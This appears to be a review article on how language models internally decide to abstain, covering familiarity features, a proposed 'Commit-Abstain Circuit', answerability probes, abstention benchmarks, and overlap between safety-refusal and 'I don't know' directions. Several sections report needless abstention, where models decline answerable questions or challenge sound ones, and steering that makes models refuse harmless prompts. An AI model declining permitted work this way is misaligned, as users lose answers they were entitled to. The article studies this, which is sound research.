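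The features attracted attention because Ferrando and colleagues could use them to change how often the chat version of Gemma 2 2B abstained. Adding the unfamiliar-name direction made the model abstain on nearly all questions about unknown names in all four categories, and even decline to say where LeBron James was born. Adding the familiar-name direction lowered the abstention rate only slightly, but it led the model to give a birth date for Wilson Brown. When the researchers edited the model's weights so that no component could write along the unfamiliar-name direction, the model abstained much less often. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

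The dictionary came from the base model, yet its features changed how often the chat model abstained. Ferrando and colleagues infer that chat training connected an existing familiarity signal to a new behaviour. The signal may also affect factual recall. Some attention heads in the later layers copy facts from the name to the end of the prompt, and they attend more to familiar names. Adding the unfamiliar-name direction reduced that attention even for familiar names.

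### Declining by default in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic proposed a fuller account based on its model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They traced which internal features made the first word of a reply more or less likely. When they gave the model the text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" without chat formatting, it guessed pickleball. When they asked the same thing as a chat question, it apologised and said it could find no record of him.

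In their account, the chat format alone activates a group of "can't answer" features, so the model tends to decline by default. The name Michael Batkin activates features for unfamiliar names, which strengthen that tendency. Features for sport push towards naming a sport, but in Batkin's case they are too weak to overcome it. When the question names Michael Jordan instead, features for known people and known answers suppress the "can't answer" group, and the model replies "Basketball".

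The researchers tested this by changing the features directly. When they strengthened the known-answer features on the Batkin question, Haiku named an apparently random sport, in one case chess. When they suppressed those features on the Jordan question, it sometimes replied with a word that suggested uncertainty. Contrary to the account, strengthening the unfamiliar-name features on the Jordan question did not make the model decline. The successful interventions also required strengths well above the features' normal values.

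The account plausibly explains one kind of hallucination, in which the model recognises a name but lacks the requested fact. Asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Haiku named a famous paper on image recognition that Karpathy did not write. Asked the same about a less famous researcher, it said it could not name one with confidence. On the Karpathy question, several of the known-person and known-answer features were active, though more weakly than for Michael Jordan. Suppressing them strongly enough made the model decline. A forecast based only on familiarity would therefore correctly predict that Haiku answers the Karpathy question, but would not predict that the answer is wrong.

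Models may also carry some information about the missing fact. Ferrando and colleagues searched the activations just before the reply for features that separate right from wrong answers among the questions that an earlier model, Gemma 2B, did answer. The best feature had an AUROC of 0.732. In ordinary text, it is active on phrases about things nobody has disclosed or established, such as a fire whose cause is still under investigation.

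### Testing the features at their normal strengths

Ferrando and colleagues added a vector about twice as long as the activation, which takes a feature far beyond the values it has on real prompts. Che and Li repeated the experiment on 400 questions about unknown names, and abstentions rose from 33.0% to 79.0%. They then set the unfamiliar-name feature at the last token of the name to a high but normal value, near the 95th percentile of what it reaches without steering. Abstentions rose by 1.5 percentage points, which is within the margin of error. When they instead set the feature at that token to the extreme value it reaches under the published steering, abstentions rose by 12.0 points.

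Che and Li's test can detect effects at normal strengths. When they set a safety-refusal direction, built with the method of Arditi and colleagues, to the value it typically has on refused prompts, refusals rose by 29 points.

In another test, Che and Li paired questions about known names with questions about unknown ones and copied a feature's value from one prompt into the other. Gemma 2 2B abstained 27.7 points more often on the unknown names. Copying the unfamiliar-name feature's value from the unknown-name prompt into the known-name prompt reproduced 12% of that gap, or about 3 points, and copying the familiar-name feature's value reproduced 5%. With 148 pairs, neither effect was distinguishable from zero.

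A test with nicknames gave a similar result for recall. The model can answer questions about the video game Battlefield Play4Free more easily when the prompt uses its full name rather than "BFP4F". Across 500 such pairs, using the common name raised accuracy by 11.2 points. Copying the whole activation at the name from the common-name prompt to the rare-name prompt recovered 10.6 of those points, while copying only the familiar-name feature lowered accuracy by 0.2 points. The activation therefore contains the information the model needs to recall the fact, but the familiar-name feature carries almost none of it.

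The trouble could lie in the dictionary rather than in the idea of familiarity, so Che and Li also tried a plain difference in means between known and unknown names:

| Model | Gap in abstention between unknown and known names | Share of the gap reproduced by copying the unknown-name value in | Share removed by copying the known-name value in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.8 points | 89% | 7% |
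| Gemma 2 2B | 27.7 points | 27% | 61% |

In Llama, a change of normal size along one direction is nearly enough to make the model abstain on a known name, but reversing that change for an unknown name hardly reduces abstention. Che and Li suggest that later components may compensate for the edit. In Gemma, by contrast, the direction matters for abstention but isn't enough to produce it. Familiarity therefore influences abstention at normal strengths, at least in these two models, but the single features in the original experiments account for little of it. Those features can still help predict abstention, because prediction requires only a reliable correlate.

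### A margin between two opening words

Apart from unfamiliar names, a model may have reason to abstain because a question has no answer or because the passage supplied with it does not contain one. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied such cases in ten chat models from five families, ranging from 3 to 14 billion parameters. They used 1,000 questions from each of three benchmarks, half of them unanswerable. The unanswerable questions in KUQ are open questions with no definitive answer, those in SQuAD 2.0 are not answered by the given passage, and those in MuSiQue need several documents, one of which is missing.

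Nguyen and colleagues reduce the choice to a comparison between two possible first tokens. They list 17 tokens that typically open an abstention, such as "Unfortunately", "Cannot", "Unclear" and "I", and call this set $\mathcal{A}$. Every other token in the vocabulary belongs to the answering set $\mathcal{C}$. If $z_t(x)$ is the model's score for token $t$ after prompt $x$, the margin is

$$\Delta(x) = \max_{t \in \mathcal{C}} z_t(x) - \max_{t \in \mathcal{A}} z_t(x)$$

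A positive margin means the model leans towards answering. On one unanswerable question, Qwen 3.5 4B had a margin of +3.25. Score differences are differences in log-probability, so its best answering token was about 26 times ($e^{3.25}$) as probable as its best abstaining token.

The sign of the margin matched what the model went on to do in 97.6% of cases. Most of the exceptions were replies that began with an answer and then abstained. However, the researchers classified the full replies by matching them against stock patterns, so both methods could miss the same unusually worded abstention.

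The margin also separates answerable from unanswerable questions, with a mean AUROC of 0.811 (range 0.640 to 0.913) over the 30 combinations of model and benchmark. Still, 27% of unanswerable questions had a positive margin, ranging from 11% for Qwen 3.5 9B to 41% for Gemma 3 4B. Nguyen and colleagues call these false commitments. They argue that such errors are failures of control, because the internal states contain evidence that the question is unanswerable and the model answers anyway. But an average over many questions can't establish this for each error, and the internal states may lack that evidence in some cases.

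### Finding the components that matter

Because the residual stream is a sum, the margin can be split among the attention heads and feed-forward networks that wrote to it. Let $c_k(x)$ be the output of component $k$ at the last prompt position, and let $d(x)$ be the output-matrix vector of the best answering token minus that of the best abstaining token. Then

$$\Delta(x) = \kappa(x) + \sum_k v_k(x), \qquad v_k(x) = d(x) \cdot c_k(x)$$

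where $\kappa(x)$ collects the terms that belong to no component. The split treats the model's final rescaling as fixed. A positive $v_k$ pushes towards answering and a negative one towards abstaining.

Large contributions are not necessarily important for telling the two kinds of question apart, so Nguyen and colleagues put a gate on each candidate component. A gate is a number $G_k$ between 0 and 1 that multiplies the component's output. They leave the model's own weights alone and adjust only the gates, in order to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. With $s(x)$ equal to +1 for answerable questions and −1 for the others, the quantity they minimise over $B$ questions is

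$$-\frac{1}{B}\sum_x s(x)\,\Delta(x \mid G) \;-\; \lambda \sum_k g_k, \qquad G_k = \frac{1}{1+e^{-g_k}}$$

with each $g_k$ in the second sum held within fixed limits. They start with $\lambda = 0$. From the result they run the procedure twice more, once with a positive $\lambda$, which pushes every gate open, and once with a negative $\lambda$, which pushes every gate shut. Irrelevant components follow the pressure. A component whose gate stays open under pressure to close gets the label "commitment-promoting", and one whose gate stays shut under pressure to open gets the label "abstention-promoting".

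Together the labelled components form the Commit-Abstain Circuit. It contains a median of 5.2% of a model's components (range 2.0% to 11.8%), and about a quarter of those in the circuit are feed-forward networks. The sum of their contributions alone has the same sign as the margin in 88.4% of cases. The researchers tested only 72 to 87 candidates per model, which limits the circuit's size. But when they tested four times as many in three of the models, the number of components with either label changed by at most two.

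The two labels are easy to misread because a gate responds to the difference between a component's average contributions on answerable and unanswerable questions. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a component that contributes +0.3 on answerable questions and +1.5 on unanswerable ones. It pushes towards answering in both cases, but is labelled "abstention-promoting" because shutting it off helps the model abstain where it should. By the same rule, a component that contributes nothing on answerable questions and −1.2 on unanswerable ones would count as "commitment-promoting", even though it pushes towards abstaining only on unanswerable questions, as an abstention signal should.

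### Whether abstention comes late and too weakly

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that a push towards answering builds up early, and that the components for abstaining act later and are often too weak to reverse it.

Adding up the contributions layer by layer gives better evidence for the timing, and it does not depend on the labels. On unanswerable questions, the total rose towards answering over the first 80% of the layers, whether the model ended up answering or abstaining. It then fell sharply when the model abstained, but kept rising until about 90% of the way through when the model answered. These sums count only each component's direct effect on the scores of the two tokens. If a middle layer detects that a question is unanswerable and a late head acts on it, the sums attribute the whole effect to the late head. So the push towards abstaining appears late in the output scores, but the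 computation behind it may start much earlier, as the middle-layer features for names suggest.

The evidence that the abstention-promoting components are weak is less convincing. On test questions, tripling their output cut false commitments from 29.6% to 19.7%. Tripling the output of the commitment-promoting components had an effect of about the same size, cutting false abstentions (answerable questions on which the model abstained) from 32.0% to 21.0%. The effects differed greatly only when the researchers multiplied the outputs by 10 or more. False abstentions fell to about 6% at a factor of 10 and almost disappeared at 100, while false commitments were about 26% at both factors.

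At such strengths, the amplified component outweighs nearly everything else in the residual stream. Nguyen and colleagues regard this as a test of what the component can do alone. But the answering set includes all but 17 tokens, so if the amplification disrupts the model's state, almost any nonsense token it produces will count as an answer. That alone could produce much of the gap. Che and Li's warning about values outside the normal range applies here too.

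When the researchers removed the commitment-promoting components, responses to 31.7% of all test questions changed from abstentions to answers, and only 3.4% changed the other way. The margin's AUROC for separating answerable from unanswerable questions also fell by 0.17 on average, compared with 0.069 when they removed the same number of random components. Nguyen and colleagues call the direction of the switches counterintuitive, but it would be expected if many of these components carry the signal that a question is unanswerable, which the labelling method allows.

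### A policy that reads the circuit

Nguyen and colleagues then trained a small neural network to decide when a model should abstain. Its inputs are the contributions $v_k$ of the circuit's 16 to 64 components, along with a few summary statistics. Unlike the margin, which predicts what the model will do, the network estimates the probability that the question is answerable. The system abstains if this estimate is below a threshold chosen using separate questions.

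Across the 30 combinations of model and benchmark, the policy's mean AUROC was 0.864, 8.2 points higher than the margin's on the same test questions. Its accuracy was 12.2 points higher than that of following the sign of the margin. A network of the same design, given an equal number of components from outside the circuit, averaged 69.4% accuracy, no real improvement on the sign of the margin, so the choice of components matters. The network's complexity matters less, since logistic regression on the policy's inputs gained 10.6 points.

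The averages hide large differences between benchmarks. Half the questions are unanswerable, so the false commitments follow from the accuracy and the false abstentions that Nguyen and colleagues report:

| Benchmark | Accuracy, margin → policy | False abstentions | False commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| KUQ | 70.7% → 92.3% | 24% → 7% | 35% → 8% |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 66.5% → 74.5% | 25% → 12% | 42% → 39% |
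| MuSiQue | 70.4% → 77.4% | 47% → 19% | 12% → 26% |
| Mean | 69.2% → 81.4% | 32.0% → 12.7% | 29.6% → 24.5% |

The policy mostly stops models from abstaining when they could answer, although Nguyen and colleagues present the circuit as an explanation of hallucination. On MuSiQue, the policy more than doubles the share of unanswerable questions that models answer. A stricter threshold would reduce those errors but cause more false abstentions. Both kinds of error fall steeply only on KUQ. The unanswerable questions there concern unsolved problems and future events, and their wording may reveal this. Nguyen and colleagues do not compare their policy with a classifier that is given only the question.

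The strongest competing method was HaMI, a published detector that reads full activations from the model's reply. The circuit policy was more accurate in 20 of the 30 combinations and does not require a reply. It also transferred to two benchmarks not used in its training. Across twelve models, including two larger ones with 27 and 35 billion parameters, mean accuracy rose from 87% to 92% on HotpotQA, another test that requires several documents, and from 67% to 76% on SelfAware, a set of questions about the limits of knowledge. The policy beat the sign of the margin in all 24 combinations and HaMI in 19.

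Nguyen and colleagues restrict their claims to unanswerable questions. Their study does not cover wrong answers to answerable questions, such as when Qwen3-1.7B named the wrong person as the 1968 Best Actor, so the policy's accuracy is little evidence of how well it would catch ordinary factual errors.

They also acknowledge that the fixed list of abstaining tokens is a limit. An abstention that begins "The passage does not mention" opens with a token from the answering set. Lists of 8 to 36 tokens gave circuits of nearly the same size, so the list's length seems to matter little, but no list of openings can capture every way of declining. In one of their examples, a passage states that many key figures of the Labour party were not returned to the Scottish Parliament, and the question asks whose key figures were returned. Ministral 3B replied that Labour's key figures did not return. They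 count this as a hallucination because the label is "unanswerable" and the reply opens with "Labour". A reader could equally take it as correcting a false premise, which Wen and colleagues' survey lists as a form of abstention.

### Which response is the default

In the account of Claude 3.5 Haiku, the model declines by default and recognition overrides that default. Kazei argues that Qwen3-1.7B instead tries to answer by default and needs a special signal to abstain. In a dictionary of 32,768 features, abstentions had clear markers, while the features most typical of wrong answers concerned only topic, phrasing and answer format.

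The pattern of Qwen's abstentions supports this. All 147 were on questions about events after the model's training data ended, and nearly all of those questions name a year. The model never abstained on 153 obscure questions about earlier events, though it got about two thirds of them wrong. If unfamiliarity alone were enough to make it abstain, it should have abstained on some of them. The failure to find a marker for wrong answers is weaker evidence, because the dictionary captures only about half of the variation in the activations and Kazei searched it at a single layer, so a marker could exist elsewhere.

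Gemma 2 fits the decline-by-default account less well than Kazei's comparison with Haiku implies. When Ferrando and colleagues removed the unfamiliar-name direction from Gemma 2 2B, abstentions fell sharply, which suggests that the model needs an active signal to abstain. Adding the familiar-name direction had only a small effect, although it should have overridden a default of declining. In Che and Li's unsteered runs, the same model abstained on only 33% of questions about unknown names. The evidence for a default of declining therefore comes mainly from Haiku, where the chat format activates the "can't answer" features.

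Training is the most likely source of the difference. Haiku guessed a sport for Michael Batkin when given bare text and declined only in the chat format, which is consistent with chat training having added a default of declining. Kazei compared three small models that answered about the same share of questions correctly, 30–32%. When they did not correctly answer a question about recent events, Llama 3.2 3B abstained 97.5% of the time and Qwen3-1.7B 37%, with Gemma 2 2B in between. Llama 3's developers trained it to decline questions that it had been answering confidently and wrongly. Kazei found no equivalent training stage in the published reports on Qwen3 and Gemma, although Ferrando and colleagues note that Gemma 2's training data included examples meant to encourage abstention.

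These models differ in many other ways, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of abstention training. Training one base model with and without abstention examples would show more clearly whether they change its default. A familiarity probe that predicts abstention well in one model may predict it poorly in another. In Qwen3-1.7B, abstention seems to depend more on whether the question concerns a recent event than on whether the name is familiar.

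## Internal signs of unanswerability and actual abstention

A language model can carry a clear internal signal that a question has no answer and still answer it. *The Curious Case of Hallucinatory (Un)answerability* (Slobodkin, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) gave an early demonstration with three instruction-tuned models of 11 to 30 billion parameters. Each prompt contained a question and a passage that often lacked the answer. The questions came from SQuAD 2.0, MuSiQue and Natural Questions, the last of which pairs real Google searches with Wikipedia paragraphs.

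They compared two ways of detecting the unanswerable questions. The first counted each abstention by the model as a prediction of "unanswerable". The second was a logistic-regression probe, trained on 800 examples, that used the last layer at the first generated token, slightly later than the last prompt position. They also tried adding a hint to the prompt about what to reply if the passage held no answer.

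The table gives the range of F1 scores across the three models for detecting unanswerable questions. The last column gives the score of a rule that calls every question unanswerable, calculated from each test set's mix of answerable and unanswerable questions.

| Dataset | Model's abstentions, plain prompt | Model's abstentions, with hint | Probe, plain prompt | Always "unanswerable" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
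| SQuAD 2.0 | 37–46 | 85–92 | 83–90 | 67 |
| Natural Questions | 6–22 | 84–86 | 86–87 | 82 |
| MuSiQue | 7–17 | 54–75 | 76–78 | 57 |

The hint greatly changed the models' behaviour, but it moved the probe's score by about a point or less in eight of the nine combinations of model and dataset. The probes could read answerability about as well when the model ignored it as when the model acted on it. They clearly detected answerability on two of the datasets, but the result on the third, Natural Questions, is weaker evidence than it looks because 69% of its test questions were unanswerable and the probes barely beat the constant rule.

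The models made some use of this information. When Slobodkin and colleagues erased it from the final layer of one model, Flan-UL2, the F1 of its abstentions on SQuAD 2.0 fell from 50.1 to 31.2. Lavi, Milo and Geva (2025), in *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, shifted the activations of two newer models along an unanswerability direction, and the models abstained in 96% of cases. They had chosen that direction from many candidates because it raised the probability of the reply "unanswerable", so its effect on behaviour is partly a result of the selection.

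Detecting answerability accurately doesn't guarantee better abstention either. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Negatives Still Matter After Calibrating Answerability Readouts*, trained probes at the last prompt position that reached AUROCs of 0.95 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.93 for Gemma 2 9B on SQuAD 2.0. When they used the probe to block answers from Qwen, the improvement over its unfiltered answers was inconclusive.

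### Llama 3.1 8B on SelfAware

The separation is clearer when there is no passage. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2023) introduced the SelfAware dataset, which has 1,032 unanswerable questions and 2,337 answerable ones. The unanswerable questions come from sites such as Quora and were kept only if all three annotators agreed they had no answer. The answerable questions come from existing quiz and reading datasets and were chosen for their similarity to the unanswerable ones.

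A 2026 experiment put all 3,369 questions to Llama 3.1 8B and recorded the activations at the last prompt position. By layer 15 of 32, a logistic-regression probe could tell answerable from unanswerable questions with a balanced accuracy of 97.4%. A small judge model, Qwen 2.5 3B, then labelled each reply as an answer or an abstention:

| | Model answered | Model abstained | Share abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
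| Answerable questions | 1,696 | 641 | 27.4% |
| Unanswerable questions | 780 | 252 | 24.4% |

Llama abstained three percentage points more often on answerable questions than on unanswerable ones, a difference within the margin of error. Its abstentions therefore hardly tracked the dataset's label. A perfect answerability probe would predict abstention here with a balanced accuracy of 48%, which is about chance.

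The experiment also trained a probe for correct abstention, which reached at most 74.1%. This figure doesn't show that the activations hold less information about abstention than about answerability, because a rule based on answerability alone would score higher. The target was positive only for the 252 unanswerable questions on which the model abstained, and negative for the other 3,117 questions. A rule that predicts correct abstention for every unanswerable question identifies all 252 but wrongly flags the 780 that the model answered. Its specificity is therefore 2,337/3,117, or 75%, and its balanced accuracy is 87.5%. The first probe had predicted answerability almost perfectly from the same model.

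The score of 74.1% therefore probably reflects how the second probe was trained. Only 7.5% of its cases were positive, and ordinary logistic regression rarely predicts such a small class unless the researcher reweights the examples or lowers the threshold.

A fairer comparison would hold answerability fixed and look for what separates the 252 from the 780. The experiment has one result of this kind, which comes from projecting the layer-15 activations onto the difference in means between answerable and unanswerable questions, with positive values on the answerable side. The unanswerable questions that Llama declined averaged −1.47, and the ones it answered averaged −1.82. Llama was therefore a little more likely to answer the unanswerable questions whose activations lay further toward the unanswerable side.

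The difference is small compared with the spread within each group (standard deviations of 1.24 and 1.05). If the scores are normally distributed, a random answered question lies further towards the unanswerable side than a random declined one about 59% of the time. The answerability direction is therefore close to useless for predicting which of these questions the model will decline. Another direction might do better, but the experiment did not look for one. The Commit-Abstain Circuit is one proposed explanation, at the level of individual components, of such gaps between internal signs of unanswerability and actual abstention.

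### What the abstentions may have tracked

The model's own lack of knowledge is a plausible candidate. *Abstain-R1* (2026) reports that SelfAware's answerable questions include 1,487 from SQuAD, 668 from TriviaQA and 182 from HotpotQA. Annotators wrote each SQuAD question about a particular paragraph, which SelfAware leaves out. Without that paragraph, a question can be very obscure, or too vague to show which event or person it concerns.

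*Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (Wagner, 2026) found that Llama answered only 42% of a sample of 150 of these questions correctly. If that rate holds for the full set, Llama would get about 1,350 answerable questions wrong. All 641 of its abstentions could be among those, which would make them sensible. They could also fall on questions it would have answered correctly. Which is true remains unknown, because the experiment that recorded the abstentions did not score correctness. Forcing Llama to answer those 641 questions and scoring the answers would test this directly.

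Wagner's measurements also explain why an answerability probe would miss abstentions of this sort. On Llama, the probe's average scores for questions the model got right and wrong differed by 0.12 standard deviations, while those for wrongly answered and unanswerable questions differed by 1.67. The probe rates a question as answerable whether or not the model has the knowledge to answer it. If Llama abstains mainly because it lacks that knowledge, its abstentions depend on a difference that this probe barely detects.

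The unanswerable questions in SelfAware concern subjective matters, imagined futures, philosophy and topics without scientific consensus. They seldom depend on recognizing an obscure name, so a familiarity signal like the one Ferrando and colleagues studied would be unlikely to trigger an abstention.

Results from *PHANTOMBENCH* (Jung and Gonen, 2026), which asks models about 62,411 invented terms and names such as "entermolecule chemistry", also fit this reading. Llama 3.1 8B gave a substantive reply to 7.3% of these queries, so it abstained on about 93%, compared with 24% of the unanswerable SelfAware questions. The prompts and judges differ, but the gap is large enough to suggest that this model abstains far more readily on unfamiliar words than on familiar words arranged into an unanswerable question.

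Whether the label or the model is wrong depends on the row of the table. For the answerable questions, the label is mostly the wrong standard for judging the model. *Beyond "I Don't Know"* (2026) points out that such labels are the same for every model, whatever each one knows. The table therefore counts a model as failing when it correctly declines a trivia question it would have got wrong.

The model is more clearly at fault on the unanswerable questions, since three people agreed that each had no answer. But the count of 780 is uncertain. A good reply to a philosophical question often sets out several views without choosing one. Wen and colleagues count this as abstention in their survey, but a small judge model may well label it an answer. The experimenters checked 15 of the judge's labels by hand and agreed with all of them, but with so few checks, the judge could still be wrong up to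 about 18% of the time.

Labels can also be wrong. Lavi and colleagues reviewed cases that their direction had misclassified, on datasets that provide a passage with each question, and judged the label incorrect in 26% of them.

The 97.4% figure is also less impressive than it looks, because much of the signal on SelfAware comes from the kind of question being asked. Wagner's probe on Llama reached an AUROC of 0.99 on SelfAware, but a classifier given only the words of the question reached 0.87. On CREPE, a set of real Reddit questions in which about a quarter rest on a false assumption, the probe scored only 0.73 and the word-based classifier 0.59.

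### How often models abstain when they should

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest test. It covers 20 datasets and six reasons to abstain: unknown answers, false premises, outdated information, subjective questions, missing context and unclear intent. In one example, a dog owner states a dose in milligrams per kilogram and asks how much to give, but doesn't mention the dog's weight. Some items are ordinary maths problems with everything before the final question deleted.

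Across 20 models, the share of such questions on which a model abstained ranged from nearly 100% on one set of known unknowns to nearly zero on MediQ, a medical dataset. Increasing model size from 8 to 405 billion parameters in the Llama 3.1 family made almost no difference on average. Accuracy and abstention rose together on the maths problems, but on questions about recent events the more accurate models abstained less. Training for step-by-step reasoning made abstention worse. The judge agreed with human labels 88% of the time, so small differences between models are unreliable.

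AbstentionBench tested models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which are now well out of date, and newer systems do much better on at least one of its tasks. *SAGE-QA* (2026) used 10,000 questions from SQuAD 2.0 and found that Claude answered 8.5% of the unanswerable ones and Gemini 11.3%. Three open-weight models answered between 29% and 51%. Fine-tuning them on the task reduced both their answers to unanswerable questions and their needless abstentions. However, SQuAD 2.0 has been public since 2018, so the models may have seen it in training, and a short passage that lacks the answer is one of the easier cases for abstention.

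For invented concepts, a model's reply depends heavily on how the question is phrased. The six main models that Jung and Gonen tested gave substantive replies to 16% of prompts that asked whether a concept exists, but to 33% of prompts that asked what it means. For Gemini 2.5 Pro on invented terms, the rates were 3% and 35%. The model could usually identify a term as invented when asked directly, but often described it anyway when the question assumed it existed. Gemma 3 12B described invented terms most often, at 73% over all prompts. Larger size again did not prevent such replies, as Llama 3 70B described invented terms about twice as often as the 8B version (51% against 26%).

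The models that abstained most on invented concepts, including Llama 3.1 8B, also tended to abstain more on common real ones. Part of their good score comes from abstaining more in general, which a benchmark with only unanswerable questions would reward.

*KGHaluBench* (Robertson, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models on questions that do have answers, asking for an overview and three specific facts about randomly chosen Wikidata entries. Abstention rates ranged from 0.33% for GPT-4.1 to 55.9% for gpt-oss-20b. Knowledge alone can't explain this range. Llama 3.1 405B and Kimi K2 had almost the same accuracy score (52.1% and 52.9%), but Llama abstained on 38% of questions and Kimi on 0.6%. The two models are not equally knowledgeable, though, because the scoring gives an abstention a third of the credit for a perfect answer.

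A tendency to abstain can be useful. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B each described the right entity in 38.8% of replies. Llama abstained on 31% of all questions and described the wrong entity in 30%, while Gemma abstained on only 2.5% and described the wrong entity in 58.7%.

All these rates depend on what counts as abstaining. In *DeclineCraft* (2026), 32.4% of replies to unanswerable questions denied the question's premise when the models had no search results. Nine of the 14 model families did this more often than they said they did not know. Counting such replies as abstentions would raise some families' rates far more than others' and change the labels a probe trains on.

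### Abstention that the prompt produces

The opposite failure is to abstain on a question that the model could have answered. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026) produced this failure by adding "Unknown" to the answer options in the prompt. They used 1,000 logic problems from the FLD and FOLIO datasets. Each problem has a set of premises and a conclusion that is either true or false. Three commercial models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.4-nano and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, first chose between "True" and "False", then chose again with "Unknown" as a third option.

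When the third option was available, the models chose it 34.5% of the time, and average accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points. GPT-5.4-nano fared worst, dropping from 61.9% to 23.2% on FLD. Adding this option had little effect on multiple-choice questions about science, medicine and general knowledge.

When Ling and colleagues replaced "Unknown" with "Triangular" or "Cerulean", the models chose the odd word at nearly the same rate, within 6.2 points. In one reply, the model wrote that it was using "Cerulean" as a placeholder for uncertainty. When the researchers removed the extra option and asked again, the models correctly answered about 66% of the problems they had previously declined. Yet when asked to explain their abstentions, the models answered at least 94.6% of the time that the problem had no determinable answer.

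Ling and colleagues conclude that the models imitate the surface form of abstention, but the results support a milder claim. Guessing between true and false gives 50%, so if the models either had the information to answer or guessed, a score of 66% means that they had it in about a third of cases ($k + (1-k)/2 = 0.66$ gives $k = 0.32$). The other two thirds could reflect real uncertainty.

The abstentions were also far from random. Without the extra option, the models were right on 79% of all problems. With it, they were right on about 91% of the problems they chose to answer (59.5% correct out of 65.5% attempted). They declined more often as the proofs got longer. The random-word result is compatible with this, since a model that is unsure may use whatever third option it has. The experiment does show that how often the models abstain depends heavily on whether the prompt offers an extra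 option, and that a good part of the extra abstention is unnecessary.

Some needless abstention seems to arise late in the computation. In 40.6% of the needless abstentions, a separate classifier judged that the model's written reasoning had reached the correct conclusion before the model answered "Unknown". Ling and colleagues applied the output matrix to every layer of Olmo-3-7B, an open model, and found that offering the "Unknown" option raised the probability of that answer mainly in the later layers. The effect was strongest after instruction tuning, and in the Gemma 4 family the gap between base and tuned models had largely closed at 26 to 31 billion parameters. The probability of "Unknown" was almost the same on problems that Olmo needlessly declined and on problems that it got wrong even without the option, so this probability alone could not identify the needless abstentions.

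Explicit instructions to be careful can have a similar effect. Wagner told Llama 3.1 8B to point out any false assumption in a question instead of answering. On CREPE, this raised the share of false premises it challenged from 0% to 74%, but it also challenged 57% of sound questions. Qwen2.5-7B challenged 76% of false premises and 78% of sound questions, so it did not distinguish between them. Kirichenko and colleagues got better results with a system prompt that lists reasons to abstain, which raised abstention on AbstentionBench without much loss of precision. This may be because CREPE's sound and unsound questions come from the same forum, while many benchmarks draw the two kinds from different sources or build one by editing the other.

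Adding an option or a line of instructions to the prompt can double or triple the abstention rate without changing the questions or whether they have answers. A probe trained to predict abstention under one prompt can therefore be very inaccurate under another.

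## Whether safety refusals and "I don't know" share an internal signal

Models often apologise and say they can't help, both when a request is harmful and when they don't know the answer. If one direction in the activations produced both replies, a single probe trained on safety refusals, which are easy to collect, could predict both. Arditi and colleagues found their refusal direction by contrasting harmful requests with harmless ones, so it doesn't show whether "I don't know" depends on the same signal. In 2026, several groups compared the refusal direction with a direction for "I don't know" and reported cosine similarities from 0.79 to about zero.

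### Matched prompts and a large overlap

*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used 213 sets of four prompts. In the example that guided the writing of the prompts, one prompt asks for the phone number of a character in a novel, which should lead to an abstention, and another asks for the number of a named neighbour, which should lead to a safety refusal. Each has a control with nearly the same wording that a model should answer. The control for the first asks for the number of the Library of Congress, and the control for the second asks for the number of the building's management office.

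Son and colleagues tested Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, plus a version of each that they had fine-tuned first to abstain and then to refuse harmful requests. They kept a set of prompts only if all six models declined both target prompts and answered both controls. For each kind of declining, they computed a direction by averaging the difference between target and control activations at the last prompt position. In the layer where the two directions were most alike, their cosine similarity was between 0.70 and 0.79, depending on the model. It was 0.78 in Qwen3.5-9B and 0.72 in Gemma 3 12B, two newer models.

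Son and colleagues also trained a probe on one kind of declining and tested it on the other. A probe trained on safety refusals and their controls correctly classified 80–86% of the abstention prompts and controls, about as well as it did on safety prompts. A probe trained on abstentions was 95–96% accurate on abstention prompts but only 58–63% accurate on safety prompts, where guessing gives 50%. They conclude that a shared component first commits the model to declining and later layers then specify the reason, and that safety refusals rely more on the shared component than abstentions do.

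A cosine is the same in either order, so it can't explain why one transfer works and the other fails. This asymmetry has other possible causes. The abstention probe may have learned to detect invented names, which separate its training examples very well but don't appear in the safety prompts. Or it may rank safety refusals above their controls but have its threshold in the wrong place, which would make accuracy low despite a good AUROC.

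Son and colleagues tested steering by adding each direction to the activations on the harmless controls. Refusals rose a lot in the fine-tuned Llama, moderately in Qwen and slightly in Gemma. In one example, adding the part specific to abstention made the reply sound more like an admission of ignorance, and adding the part specific to safety made it sound more like a policy refusal. But a safety direction makes models refuse harmless prompts of almost any sort, so more refusals on the abstention controls are weak evidence of a shared mechanism. They did not try subtracting the safety direction on questions that a model declines for lack of knowledge, which would be more informative.

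### The arithmetic of a "common component"

Son and colleagues also define a common direction halfway between the two. They report that each direction has a projection of 0.92 to 0.95 on it, and conclude that the dominant part of each is shared. This number contains no information beyond the cosine. Let $u$ and $v$ be the two directions, each of length 1, with cosine $c = u \cdot v$. Their sum has squared length

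$$\lVert u+v \rVert^2 = 1 + 1 + 2c = 2(1+c)$$

so the projection of $u$ on the bisector is

$$u \cdot \frac{u+v}{\lVert u+v \rVert} = \frac{1+c}{\sqrt{2(1+c)}} = \sqrt{\frac{1+c}{2}}$$

Both directions have the same projection onto $v$, and the remaining part of each has length $\sqrt{(1-c)/2}$. For cosines of 0.70 and 0.79, the formulas give projections of 0.92 and 0.95 and remainders of 0.39 and 0.32, matching the published values.

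Two unrelated directions, with a cosine of 0, would still score 0.71 because a line halfway between perpendicular vectors is 45 degrees from each. The squared cosine is a better measure of overlap because it is zero when the directions are unrelated. It gives the share of one direction's squared length that lies along the other. For Son and colleagues' models it ranges from 0.49 to 0.63, so the overlap is large, but about half of each direction is not shared.

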